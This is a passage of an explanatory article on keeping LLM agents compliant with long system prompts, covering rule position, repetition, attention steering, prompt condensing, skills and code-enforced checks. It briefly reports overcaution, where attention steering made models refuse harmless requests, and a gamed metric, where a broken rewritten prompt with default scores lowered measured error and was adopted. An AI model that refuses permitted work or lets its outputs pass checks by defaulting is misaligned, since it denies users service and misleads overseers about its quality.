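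When a request goes to the wrong agent, the language model may not have made the choice. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system for monitoring computer networks that divided 351 requests among four agents. It applied keyword rules first and used a language model only if none of them matched. Many requests for data began with words like "Show me", and the keyword rules either sent these to the agent that draws charts or failed to route them at all. The language model on its own sent most of them to the right agent, but the keyword rules took precedence in the combined system. A developer who saw only that requests went to the wrong agents might have rewritten the model's instructions to no effect.

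None of these studies moved a routing rule within a system prompt, so they don't directly estimate how much rule 40's position matters. They suggest that the order of destinations matters little when the shop has only a few clearly different agents, but a great deal when two agents have nearly identical descriptions. The developer can test position on saved conversations, first by reversing the list of agents and then by moving rule 40 to the top of the prompt. If the agent keeps the same billing questions each time instead of routing them, the developer can next change the description of what counts as a billing question.

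## Moving critical instructions to the front and repeating them

Front-loading means moving the most important rules to the start of the prompt. When the shop's developer moves the identity check from 39th place to first, the 38 rules that were above it each move down one place. If a rule's position determines how much compliance with it drops, front-loading changes which rules are affected but not the total drop.

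Going by Kutomanov's curve for word swaps, the identity check would gain roughly 0.6 logits, enough to raise compliance from 70% to 81%. The other 38 rules would lose about 0.6 logits between them, or 0.016 each, so a rule that the agent follows 95% of the time would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If all forty rules were equally important and equally difficult, the gain and the losses would cancel out. The move makes sense because a missed identity check can harm the shop far more than an unfriendly reply.

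Only a few rules can benefit from moving to the front. The curve is almost flat over the first eight places, so about eight critical rules can share the front with little loss to any of them. The 20th rule loses about a third of a logit, so if half the prompt is marked as critical, the last of those rules will benefit much less.

Moving the identity check to the front also puts it about 11,000 tokens further from the model's output. If the model gives more weight to recent text, this could cancel some of the benefit early in a session, but the added distance matters less as the context grows. The move also doesn't reduce the number of rules, change the agent's habits or make refund requests easier to recognize.

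The evidence suggests that moving an instruction to the front helps most when it conflicts with another. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually follow the first of two conflicting lines in a system message, so it makes sense to put the identity check above rule 6. Front-loading may also help with long lists, although the IFScale results suggest that the benefit shrinks when a list is far too long for the model. In a short file without conflicts, there is little to gain. McMillan found no clear effect of position in a 250-line file, and order hardly mattered in Vasileva's lists of up to twelve constraints. Front-loading could even reduce compliance in a model that follows later rules better, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did in one benchmark.

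Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested worked examples instead of rules and also found that the best position depends on the model. They moved an unchanged block of five examples between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message, testing ten open models on eight tasks. The start of the system prompt was best on average. In news classification, it was also best for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, but the 70-billion-parameter version did best with the examples at the end of the system prompt.

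### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommend

The companies mostly advise on how to order instructions, documents and questions within a request, and give little advice on how to order forty rules.

In August 2026, an OpenAI help page advised developers to put instructions at the beginning of the prompt. Its examples use a placeholder for the text the model has to work on, so "instructions" here means what to do with that text.

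Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gave nearly the opposite advice in December 2026, but only for inputs of 20,000 tokens or more. It recommends putting long documents near the top, above the question, instructions and examples. Anthropic had already recommended putting instructions at the end of the prompt for Claude 2, so that the model would recall them as well as possible. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that putting the question at the end improved responses by up to 30% in tests, but the December 2026 section on long contexts no longer gives that figure.

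As of June 2026, a Google Cloud prompt template starts with the instructions and ends with an optional recap that emphasizes the constraints and output format. For long inputs, Google's Gemini 3 guide recommends putting the question after the material and connecting them with a short phrase, according to Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

| Company | What goes first | What goes last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Instructions | The text to work on |
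| Anthropic, December 2026 (long inputs) | Documents | Question, instructions and examples |
| Google Cloud, June 2026 | Instructions | A recap of the main constraints |
| Google, Gemini 3 guide (long inputs) | Context | Question |

Input length could explain much of the disagreement. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) found that, with short requests, models followed instructions about harmful topics better when the instructions came before the user's request than after it.

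An agent's system prompt comes before the conversation and the tool results, so rule 39 does too, wherever the developer puts it in the prompt. The developer can therefore follow Anthropic's order for long inputs only by repeating the instructions later in the session.

### Repeating a rule later in the session

Repeating a rule adds a copy without moving the other rules. If the copy is placed after the customer's latest message, such as a refund request, it is close to the model's output however long the session has been. Its tokens can also attend to that message, which the original's tokens can't do because they come before it.

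Venkateswaran and Contractor tested repetition in five-turn conversations. Accuracy fell by about 20% over the conversation when the instructions appeared only at the start, but by only about 5% when they were repeated at every turn. Repetition also helped in MMMT-IF and *The Compliance Gap*, but none of these tests separates the effect of repeating instructions from the effect of placing them closer to the answer.

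Anthropic suggests putting reminders in the user's turn in very long conversations. For long agent loops with Claude Fable 5.1, it advises developers to send a system message after each round of tool results, telling the model to make independent tool calls together. The shop could send its identity check instruction the same way, although Anthropic gives no evidence that the method works for other rules.

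### Reminders when the model has a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether a model drops a formatting instruction when it also has to do a second task. The instructions were of 15 types, such as ending with an exact phrase, using only capital letters or avoiding commas. Each was part of a writing task, to which Mittal added a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarize. Three models answered more than 8,000 prompts, and programs checked every answer.

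A second version of the prompt put the formatting instruction under a heading marked as important and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." The table shows compliance with the original prompt, then with the second version.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Trivia question | 82%, 93% | 83%, 92% | 88%, 92% |
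| Multiple-choice question | 82%, 95% | 77%, 92% | 86%, 93% |
| One arithmetic problem | 84%, 95% | 79%, 92% | 82%, 90% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71%, 96% | 84%, 100% | 84%, 100% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 67%, 93% | 72%, 100% | 70%, 98% |
| News summary | 78%, 98% | 79%, 100% | 87%, 100% |

The added task lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points, close to the 2–21% in Mittal's summary. Compliance fell most for requirements due at the end of the answer. With one arithmetic problem, compliance with the instruction to end with an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for the other two models. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall. Each type had only six prompts, so these figures are rough.

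The model may still remember the instruction in many of these failures. Mittal examined 187 answers that solved the added task but broke a formatting instruction that the model had followed when the task was absent. In 44 of them, the model wrote the required ending partway through and then continued. For example, o4-mini had to finish a rap song with "Peace!", write nothing after that, and also summarize a news article. It ended the song correctly, then wrote the summary. In another 19 answers, the model applied an instruction about the whole response to only one part of it. The added task had made it less clear what the instruction covered. The shop's rating protocol could fail similarly if the agent rates a case and the customer then raises a second problem.

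The recovery to 90–100% is also weaker evidence for reminders than it looks. The first version included both the original writing task and the added task. The version with the reminder kept the formatting instruction but removed the writing task, leaving only the added task. When that task was one arithmetic problem, the model's answers were about half as long. This could explain why compliance often rose above the level with no added task. Mittal acknowledges changing several things at once in the second version without testing each separately.

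A smaller experiment compared prompts that were identical except for the closing reminder. Each prompt contained a writing topic, up to five formatting constraints and up to three arithmetic problems. Averaged over all combinations of constraints and problems, the reminder raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek, and from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama. Each average rests on about 120 prompts, so even the largest gain could easily be chance. Individual combinations showed both large gains and large losses, but each had only ten prompts, so two or three answers could produce such swings.

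A generic reminder also doesn't mention identity checks, so it can't point the model to rule 39 as a restatement would. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each constraint when there are several, but didn't test this. The prompts averaged under 900 tokens, so the results don't show how well a reminder works when the original rule is tens of thousands of tokens away.

The formatting instruction also lowered accuracy. On one arithmetic problem, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 86% with the instruction. The most extreme comparison shows a fall from 93% to 27%, but it also increases the number of problems from one to three. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 10 points across the three models.

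### Repeating the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent models the entire input twice. The second copy lets every part of the prompt attend to every other part, which the causal mask prevents when the prompt appears only once. They tested seven models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and two artificial list tasks.

When models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected from the causal mask. In a task where the model had to return the 25th name from a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the input to the same length with periods didn't help, so the gain came from the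 repeated content.

When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that reasoning often begins by restating the request, which makes a second copy unnecessary. This matters to developers choosing a model today because reasoning is always on in some models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic.

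What the developer repeats also matters. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question in question-answering tests, and this neither helped nor hurt. None of these experiments tested whether models follow standing rules, so they give the shop little reason to send all 12,000 tokens twice.

### Token costs and contradictory copies

Suppose the shop's software adds a 60-token copy of the identity check at each of 30 turns and leaves every copy in the context. This adds 1,800 tokens, while adding the whole system prompt each time would add 360,000, more than many context windows hold. The model also processes the earlier copies again at every turn, which over the session comes to about 28,000 extra tokens with the short copy and 5.6 million with the full prompt. Deleting the previous copy before adding a new one keeps the context short.

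Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt didn't increase response time, except for Claude models on very long requests. They note that repeating a very long prompt may be impossible.

Copies can also come to contradict each other. Suppose the shop starts requiring the identity check only for refunds above $50, and the developer changes rule 39 but forgets the reminder. The agent then has two conflicting rules in separate messages, and which one it follows depends on the model. According to the prompting guide *OpenAI Prompting*, GPT-5 uses up reasoning tokens trying to reconcile contradictory instructions, while Claude picks one and proceeds. The developer can avoid the problem by storing the rule once and having the software insert it in both places.

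Too much emphasis can cause a different error. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may call a tool too often if the prompt uses phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". If the shop repeats its identity-check instruction in such terms, the agent might check customers who only want to know when a parcel will arrive.

### Raising attention on chosen text

Attention steering directly increases a rule's attention weight while the model is running. The developer marks the passage containing the rule, and software changes the attention calculation to give it a larger share. The best-known early method, PASTA, dates from 2023. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) compares PASTA with a successor, SpotLight, and introduces another method, InstABoost.

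The table shows each method applied to a passage that gets 0.2% of a head's attention. After the change, each method rescales the weights to add up to 100% again.

| Method | Operation | New share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Multiplies the weight of all other text by 0.01, in selected heads | 17% |
| SpotLight | Raises the passage towards a target share (here 10%), in every head | 9% |
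| InstABoost | Multiplies the passage's weight by a constant (here 10), in every head | 2% |

PASTA requires searching for the right heads. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) puts the search at one run for every combination of example, layer and head. With 100 examples and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that is 102,400 runs. The same paper found that PASTA's recommended strength made the model worse at following formatting instructions.

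SpotLight doesn't need this search, and it adds less attention when the passage already has more. Venkateswaran and Contractor, who developed it, tested seven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On prompts with one to three formatting instructions, Llama 3.1 8B followed all of them in 51% of its answers with SpotLight, up from 42% without it. In the five-turn conversations, SpotLight cut the average decline in accuracy from 18.2% to 9.3%. Repeating the instructions at every turn, which any developer can do, may reduce the decline just as much.

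InstABoost raised Llama 3 8B's success rate from 69% to 88% on instructions to express an emotion, and from 86% to 92.5% on instructions to adopt a persona. It made no difference to question answering. Guardieiro and colleagues tested simple instructions and left open whether the method works for longer ones, such as the shop's rating protocol.

A model that attends too much to one instruction neglects the rest of the prompt. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked how it would define art. When SpotLight's attention target was set to 40%, the model wrote about being sad and did not answer the question. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's experiments, PASTA made two models refuse every harmless test request that resembled a harmful one.

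Boosting can also strengthen a rule when it doesn't apply. *The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that these methods can only amplify an instruction, not weaken it when it misfires. An adaptive method may help, since *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when it changed which text it emphasized as the model reasoned.

Newer methods have reduced the computing cost. PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which fast attention software such as FlashAttention avoids storing. InstABoost's constant boost is compatible with such software, according to *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026). Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change the marked tokens' key vectors before the model computes any attention scores:

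k′ = k + gPk

Here k is the original key, P selects directions the researchers found to be associated with relevant text, and g sets the strength. Their method, SEKA, added about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA. They also report that highlighting the middle of a long context can reverse the usual U-shaped retrieval curve, so more attention can evidently make up for a poor position, at least in retrieval.

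All these methods need access to the model's internal calculations. Developers can add the necessary code to an open-weight model they run themselves, but not to Claude, GPT or Gemini when they use them through the company's ordinary interface. Most developers can therefore change only the text of the prompt.

### Testing position in a working prompt

In its prompting guide for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) encourages developers to run experiments because no single approach to prompting suits every problem. The shop's developer can test position on saved conversations that stop just before a refund, using a copy of the refund tool that moves no money:

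1. Keep the wording of all forty rules fixed, and choose two places for the identity check, such as first and 39th.
2. For each run, shuffle the other 39 rules. Rules that refer to each other should stay together.
3. Give the agent the same saved conversation and the same shuffled order with the identity check in each of the two places. This keeps the length of the session equal.
4. Let the agent continue, and use the log to count how often a successful identity check comes before the refund.

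The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that the developer wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the compliance rates in the two places and p̄ their average. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent runs per position is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Compliance in the two places | Runs per position |
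|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 93 |
| 81% and 70% | 239 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |
| 95% and 91% | 638 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,377 |

With 50 runs per position, the developer would detect a real difference between 70% and 60% less than one time in five. Two sets of 356 runs use about 8.5 million tokens for the system prompt, plus more for the conversations.

The runs also have to be independent. Ten refunds in one session don't count as ten runs, because an agent that skips the first check may be more likely to skip the rest. Kutomanov cites work by Miller showing that, when test questions are related, the true margin of error can be three times what a simple calculation gives. It is safest to count one refund per session and use many different conversations. Because each conversation is tested with the rule in each place, the developer can also use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the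 outcome changed. This usually detects smaller differences with the same number of runs.

If compliance is higher with the identity check in first place, the developer can rerun the test without rule 6 to see how much of the gain comes from the conflict between the two rules. The developer can also test repetition by leaving the identity check in 39th place and adding a copy after the customer's latest message. This test also needs some conversations without a refund, to count unnecessary identity checks.

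## Shorter prompts, rules enforced in code, and long-context models

Moving rules to the start of the prompt or repeating them doesn't reduce the number of rules the agent has to follow. A developer can also shorten the prompt by condensing its text, loading some rules only when they are relevant, or enforcing some rules in ordinary software. Alternatively, the developer can keep the prompt and switch to a model with a larger context window.

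### Condensing a short prompt

Condensing means cutting, merging or rewording rules. In this constructed example, the shop's developer does all three:

| Step | Before | After | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | "The refund tool takes an order number and an amount in dollars." | | The currency, unless the tool's own description gives it |
| Merge | "Check the customer's identity before any refund. If the check fails, hand the case to a person." "Check the customer's identity before changing a delivery address. If the check fails, leave the address unchanged." | "Check the customer's identity before any refund or address change. If the check fails, hand the case to a person." | The separate instruction for address changes |
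| Reword | "If a customer asks about an invoice, a payment method or being charged twice, hand the case to the billing agent without answering first." | "Hand billing questions to the billing agent." | The examples, and the ban on answering first |

The new text has 27 words instead of 70, but it changes the agent's job. The agent now sends every address change that fails the identity check to a person, and it no longer has the example that would help it recognize "You took the money twice" as a billing question. A more careful version has 38 words: "Check the customer's identity before any refund or address change. If it fails, hand refunds to a person and leave addresses unchanged. Hand questions about invoices, payment methods or double charges to the billing agent without answering first."

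The agent has to do as much under the careful version as under the original. Kutomanov found that longer lists lower compliance with every rule, but those lists contained separate word swaps. It's unclear whether a model would treat a merged rule as one rule or two.

### How much a prompt can lose

Hou and Yang (2026) tested shortened system prompts in *Control Under Compression*. They wrote nine prompts for tool-using agents, including one for handling refunds, and shortened each by several methods. Three Qwen models then attempted 225 tasks in simulated environments, where programs checked both the result and whether the agent followed the rules. With the full prompts, the models succeeded 93.8% of the time.

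| What the shortened prompt keeps | 75% of the length | 50% | 35% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sections, chosen by fixed priorities | 92.4% | 67.9% | 47.0% | 20.4% |
| A language model's rewrite | 92.7% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| The riskiest rules and those they depend on | 80.4% | 49.5% | 39.0% | 21.2% |
| Only the beginning | 55.4% | 22.1% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Two of the methods could remove a quarter of the text with little harm, but every method did serious damage when it cut the text in half. LLMLingua, a published program that deletes individual tokens, did worst at that length, with 10% success. None of its shortened prompts kept all the tool names and other identifiers the agent needed.

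In the last row, removing the final quarter of the prompt lowered the models' success rate from 93.8% to 55.4%, so they must have been using the text late in the prompt. These prompts averaged 1,451 tokens, though, about an eighth of the length of the shop's prompt.

The test was much better at detecting harm than benefit, because the models could improve by only 6 points. The prompts also contained little that could be cut, since Hou and Yang classed 164 of the 169 rules as mandatory. A prompt that has been patched for years may contain more duplication. The safe length depends on how much of the text is essential. Among the half-length prompts built from the riskiest rules, success was 85.3% when all the rules identified as mandatory still fit and 31.6% when they didn't.

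Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, tested two ways of shortening skills, which are sets of instructions for one kind of task. On 40 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 42.5% of the time with the original skills, 44.2% when a program had removed whole sentences, and 29.2% to 37.5% when a language model had rewritten them. None of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The cut skills also kept 78% of the original length, while the rewritten ones kept 55% to 66%, so the gap between them could come from the amount of text removed rather than the method.

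Shorter skills didn't make the agent cheaper to run. Providers charge less for input that repeats from one call to the next, and 95% of the input in these runs qualified for the lower price. Much of the shop's system prompt would probably qualify too. Hou and Yang saved 17% to 19% by removing a quarter of their prompts, but their runs used far fewer tokens.

### Working without the file

Deleting a set of instructions is the most drastic way to condense it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, mostly from ETH Zurich, tested four coding agents with and without AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files. The agents worked on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known projects whose developers had written such a file.

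On the less-known projects, the agents solved an average of 59.6% of tasks without a file, 57.8% with a file written by a language model, and 62.0% with the developers' own file. On the popular projects, a file written by a language model lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point. The first version of the paper concluded that these files tend to reduce success, but the revised version finds no statistically significant effect. Files written by language models more clearly raised the average cost, by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

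Costs rose because the agents followed the files. They used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the material on testing from the files given to GPT-5.2, costs fell by 21% on the less-known projects and 16% on the popular ones, with no significant change in success. Deleting a rule can therefore save money by reducing the agent's work, even when the shorter text itself saves almost nothing.

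Much of the text in these files repeated other documentation. After the researchers removed all other documentation from the less-known projects, files written by language models raised success by 2.7% on average. A developer who wants to condense a prompt can start by cutting facts the agent can easily find elsewhere. File length had no clear relationship with success, although the developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words.

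Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, though the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per session without the file and 2.4 times with it. That comparison covers only a few tasks, but it illustrates how a rule can change an agent's behavior without changing its success rate.

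The same applies to the identity check. If the shop's developer deleted rule 39 and measured only completed requests, the rule would look useless.

### Loading rules on demand

Skills let a developer shorten the starting context without deleting any instructions. At the start of a session, the context contains only each skill's name and a short description. The agent opens the full instructions if it decides the skill is relevant. The shop could turn its rating protocol into a skill with the description "Use when a case is finished." The protocol would then stay out of the context until shortly before the agent needs it.

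A sub-agent is a separate agent that handles one part of the work with its own, shorter prompt. The shop's main agent could hand every refund to a sub-agent whose prompt contains only the refund rules. The sub-agent would have far fewer rules to follow alongside the identity check, but the main agent would still have to recognize refund requests and hand them over.

In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared loading skills on demand with loading them all at the start. They hid a random code in each skill and asked three small Qwen models for the code that matched a subject, such as travel. With 50 skills, the models succeeded 13% to 40% of the time when all the skills were loaded at the start, and 64% to 72% when they loaded skills on demand. Loading on demand also used 71% to 82% fewer tokens. With 100 skills, the full texts exceeded the 32,000-token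 context window in every run.

Loading on demand wasn't always better. With 20 skills, Qwen3-8B succeeded 68% of the time with everything loaded and 38% with loading on demand. More importantly for the shop, the request itself included an instruction to look for a skill, whereas a working agent has to open the file without being prompted, in the middle of another task.

### When the agent never opens the file

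When rules are loaded on demand, a model can also miss a rule because it never loads it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that in 56% of test cases, coding agents never opened a skill containing documentation for the company's web framework. The agents passed every test when a condensed version of the documentation was in AGENTS.md, which was always in the context. With skills, they passed at most 79%, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*.

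In a larger-scale study, *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight models 82 tasks, along with the skills each task needed and up to 1,000 unrelated ones. As the number of unrelated skills rose from zero to 1,000, the share of relevant skills the models opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

When choosing skills was their only job, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones from the largest library, but they did much worse when they had to choose while carrying out the task. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills and then opened only one.

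Length alone doesn't explain the decline. On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the unrelated skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, and the share of relevant skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Asking the agents to consider skills before starting raised the share only to 44.6%.

The shop would have only a few skills, so the result without unrelated skills is the closest comparison. Even there, the agents left about a quarter of the relevant skills unopened. That might be tolerable for a rating protocol, but skipping an identity check would be a serious failure, and it wouldn't show up in a count of completed refunds. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of relevant skills the agent opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% as the library grew, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

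One remedy is a separate step that chooses the skills before the agent starts work. With 1,000 unrelated skills, this raised GLM-5's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%. However, Liu and colleagues note that a fixed choice can leave out a skill that becomes necessary later. This could happen when a customer asks about a delivery and then requests a refund.

The shop's software can avoid this by loading a rule in response to an event. For example, it could add the rating protocol whenever the agent tries to close a case. The agent would still have to apply the protocol correctly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) finds that agents sometimes follow a skill mechanically, miss one of its conditions, or carry over assumptions that no longer hold.

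### Enforcing rules in code

Ordinary software can enforce the identity check without relying on the agent to remember it. The refund tool could work as follows:

1. The agent asks the tool to pay a refund.
2. The tool looks in the session's records for a successful identity check on this customer.
3. If there is one, the tool pays the refund.
4. If there isn't, the tool pays nothing and returns the message "Refund refused. Check the customer's identity first."

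With this tool, the agent can't pay an unchecked refund, wherever rule 39 is in the prompt. The refusal also puts the rule at the end of the context just when it applies. The developer should probably keep a short version of the rule in the prompt so that the agent doesn't promise a refund before the check.

Developers can also enforce a rule by requiring a tool call. Many model interfaces let them make the model call a particular tool on its next turn. The shop's software could force an identity check after a refund request, but it would first have to recognize the request. If it forced the check on every turn, the agent would also check customers who only wanted a delivery date.

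For the rating protocol, the developer can give the agent a form with a required score field for each of the four criteria. The software keeps the case open until the form is complete. Some systems enforce the form while the model is writing, by blocking any token that would make it invalid.

The order of the fields can matter too. Wahi tried to improve a language model's quality ratings of 54 sets of source code. Four rounds of changes to the scoring instructions didn't increase its exact agreement with the reference scores. Requiring the explanation before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, but that is only five more matches, and only three more than with the original instructions. Of the 54 reference scores, 39 came from a language model calibrated on human scores.

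Software shouldn't fill in missing fields with default values. In an early version of Wahi's system, a model rewriting the rating prompt replaced all the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The ratings then came back without scores, and the software entered a 3 for each one. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken prompt. If the shop's software entered default scores, the log wouldn't show which ratings had been skipped.

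Code can also handle the handover that the routing rule requires. The shop could offer customers a "Billing" button, or require the customer-service agent to categorize each request. Software would then send any request marked as billing to the billing agent before the customer-service agent could answer. The customer-service agent might still choose the wrong category.

| Rule | What code can guarantee | What still depends on the model |
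|---|---|---|
| Tone (rule 1) | The reply contains no banned words | Whether the reply is friendly |
| Rating protocol (rule 38) | Every closed case has four scores | Whether the scores are fair |
| Identity check (rule 39) | Every refund follows a successful check | Whether the agent recognizes a refund request |
| Routing (rule 40) | Every case marked as billing goes to the billing agent | Whether the agent marks the right cases |

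Code is least useful for enforcing rules about manner or judgment. A program can roughly count the questions in a reply, so it could have caught the career agent asking several at once, which Nepal and colleagues found in about 40% of replies. The same program couldn't detect when the agent agreed too readily, but stronger wording of the rule against this may have helped. The agent praised or reassured people in 84% of its replies under a mild warning and 52% under a firmer one, though the two groups of participants also differed.

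A second language model can check such rules, but it also makes mistakes. In one of Wahi's examples, a judge model praised the error handling in code that silently discarded every error and contained passwords, and gave the code 4 out of 5.

### Checking an answer and repairing it

Software can also check a reply before the customer sees it and send it back for changes. Elder and colleagues developed several versions of this method, which they call Instruction Boosting. In the simplest version, a language model acting as a judge identifies the instructions a draft breaks, and the model then rewrites the draft. In the most effective practical version, the model writes five new drafts and the judge picks the one that seems to follow the most instructions.

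The method raised compliance by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and by up to 4 with ten, where Llama 3.3 70B rose from 66% to 70%. Rewriting the first answer helped more than writing five new ones. Telling the model why its draft had failed made the gain slightly smaller.

The judge was a weak point, right only 73% of the time. When programs picked the best of the five drafts instead, the chosen drafts followed 75% of the instructions in the ten-instruction case, which is the upper limit for choosing among these drafts. Compliance tended to be lower when more pairs of instructions clashed. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may repair their answers better.

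Rewriting can introduce new errors. With ten instructions, 7 of the 538 answers that Llama rewrote no longer addressed the question. The method also takes several extra model calls, so the customer waits longer.

Repair works for rules about the text of a reply, such as its tone or format, but it comes too late for an action the agent has already taken. The shop's software can hold back an unfriendly message and fix it, but it has to check a refund before the tool sends the money.

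### What a larger context window changes

When a conversation outgrows the context window, software may drop the oldest text, including rules. This may have happened in the 50-turn conversations that Canaverde and colleagues tested, and a larger window can prevent it. But the shop's 72,000 tokens already fit in a 200,000-token window, so switching to a one-million-token window wouldn't give the agent access to any more of its rules.

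A larger window also doesn't make a model weigh all text equally. The attention formula adds up scores for the tokens in the context and doesn't use the window's maximum size. With the same trained weights and 72,000 tokens, raising the limit would leave every attention weight unchanged. A different model with a larger window might use distant text better, but that would be due to its training and design.

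A model's effective context length is the longest input it can handle well, which is often shorter than its context window. RULER, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, set the standard for handling a length well at the score that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 achieved with 4,000 tokens. All the models in the original test had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the standard at that length.

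NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, made retrieval harder by avoiding words shared by the question and the answer. For instance, a model might have to work out who has been to Dresden from a statement that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% with short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The shop's agent faces a similar problem when a customer complains of a double charge without using the word "billing".

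### Recall and refusal up to 512,000 tokens

Eliav's second experiment, from July 2026, tested newer models on a made-up encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated every entry, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. They received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text in four formats: plain text, prose, tables and Markdown.

Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98% of direct questions correctly in every format. Clear differences appeared at 128,000 tokens, where Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right with plain text but 82% to 87% with the other formats. No format was best overall, since plain text gave Claude Sonnet 5 its highest score at 512,000 tokens. Each of these scores comes from just 20 questions, asked three times.

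The models also had to judge false statements, such as a wrong diameter for a star. They rarely agreed with the false figure, but as the text grew, they more often replied that they didn't have enough information. The table shows how often they gave this reply and the range of recall scores across formats.

| Model | Longest text tested | Recall at that length | Refused to judge, 2,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Longest text |
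|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 128,000 tokens | 38–87% | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 512,000 tokens | 67–87% | 15% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 512,000 tokens | 93–100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Eliav concludes that refusals rise as each model approaches its own limit. The trend is real, but it is hard to tell where each model's limit is. Claude Haiku refused most of these questions at 64,000 tokens, about a third of its window, while 512,000 tokens is only about half of Claude Sonnet 5's window. Gemini's refusal rate was 35% at 256,000 tokens and lower at 512,000.

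The Haiku result at 64,000 tokens also shows a gap between recalling a fact and using it. The model could answer almost every direct question about the encyclopedia, yet it usually refused to correct a false statement, even though the right figure was in the text. Following a standing rule takes a further step, because the model has to apply the rule without being asked about it.

GPT-6 Astra's retrieval scores suggest that models released since July may recall facts better in very long texts. But better retrieval may not be enough, because a longer context can lower performance even when the model retrieves everything it needs (Du and colleagues, 2025, cited in Liu and colleagues' study of skills).

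### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedies work on different causes of skipped rules, and most of them bring a risk of their own.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a rule to the front | A late place in a long list, or a conflict with an earlier rule | Other rules move down |
| Repeating a rule during the session | Distance from the model's output | The copies can come to contradict each other |
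| Condensing | Too many rules, duplicates and contradictions | A condition or example gets lost |
| Loading rules on demand | Too many rules in the context at once | The agent never opens the rule |
| Enforcing a rule in code | Any cause, if software can detect the violation | Software can't judge manner or meaning |
| Checking and repairing | Any cause, if the error is in a reply not yet sent | The judge makes mistakes, and replies take longer |
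| A larger context window | Loss of a rule when the context overflows | No help if everything already fits |
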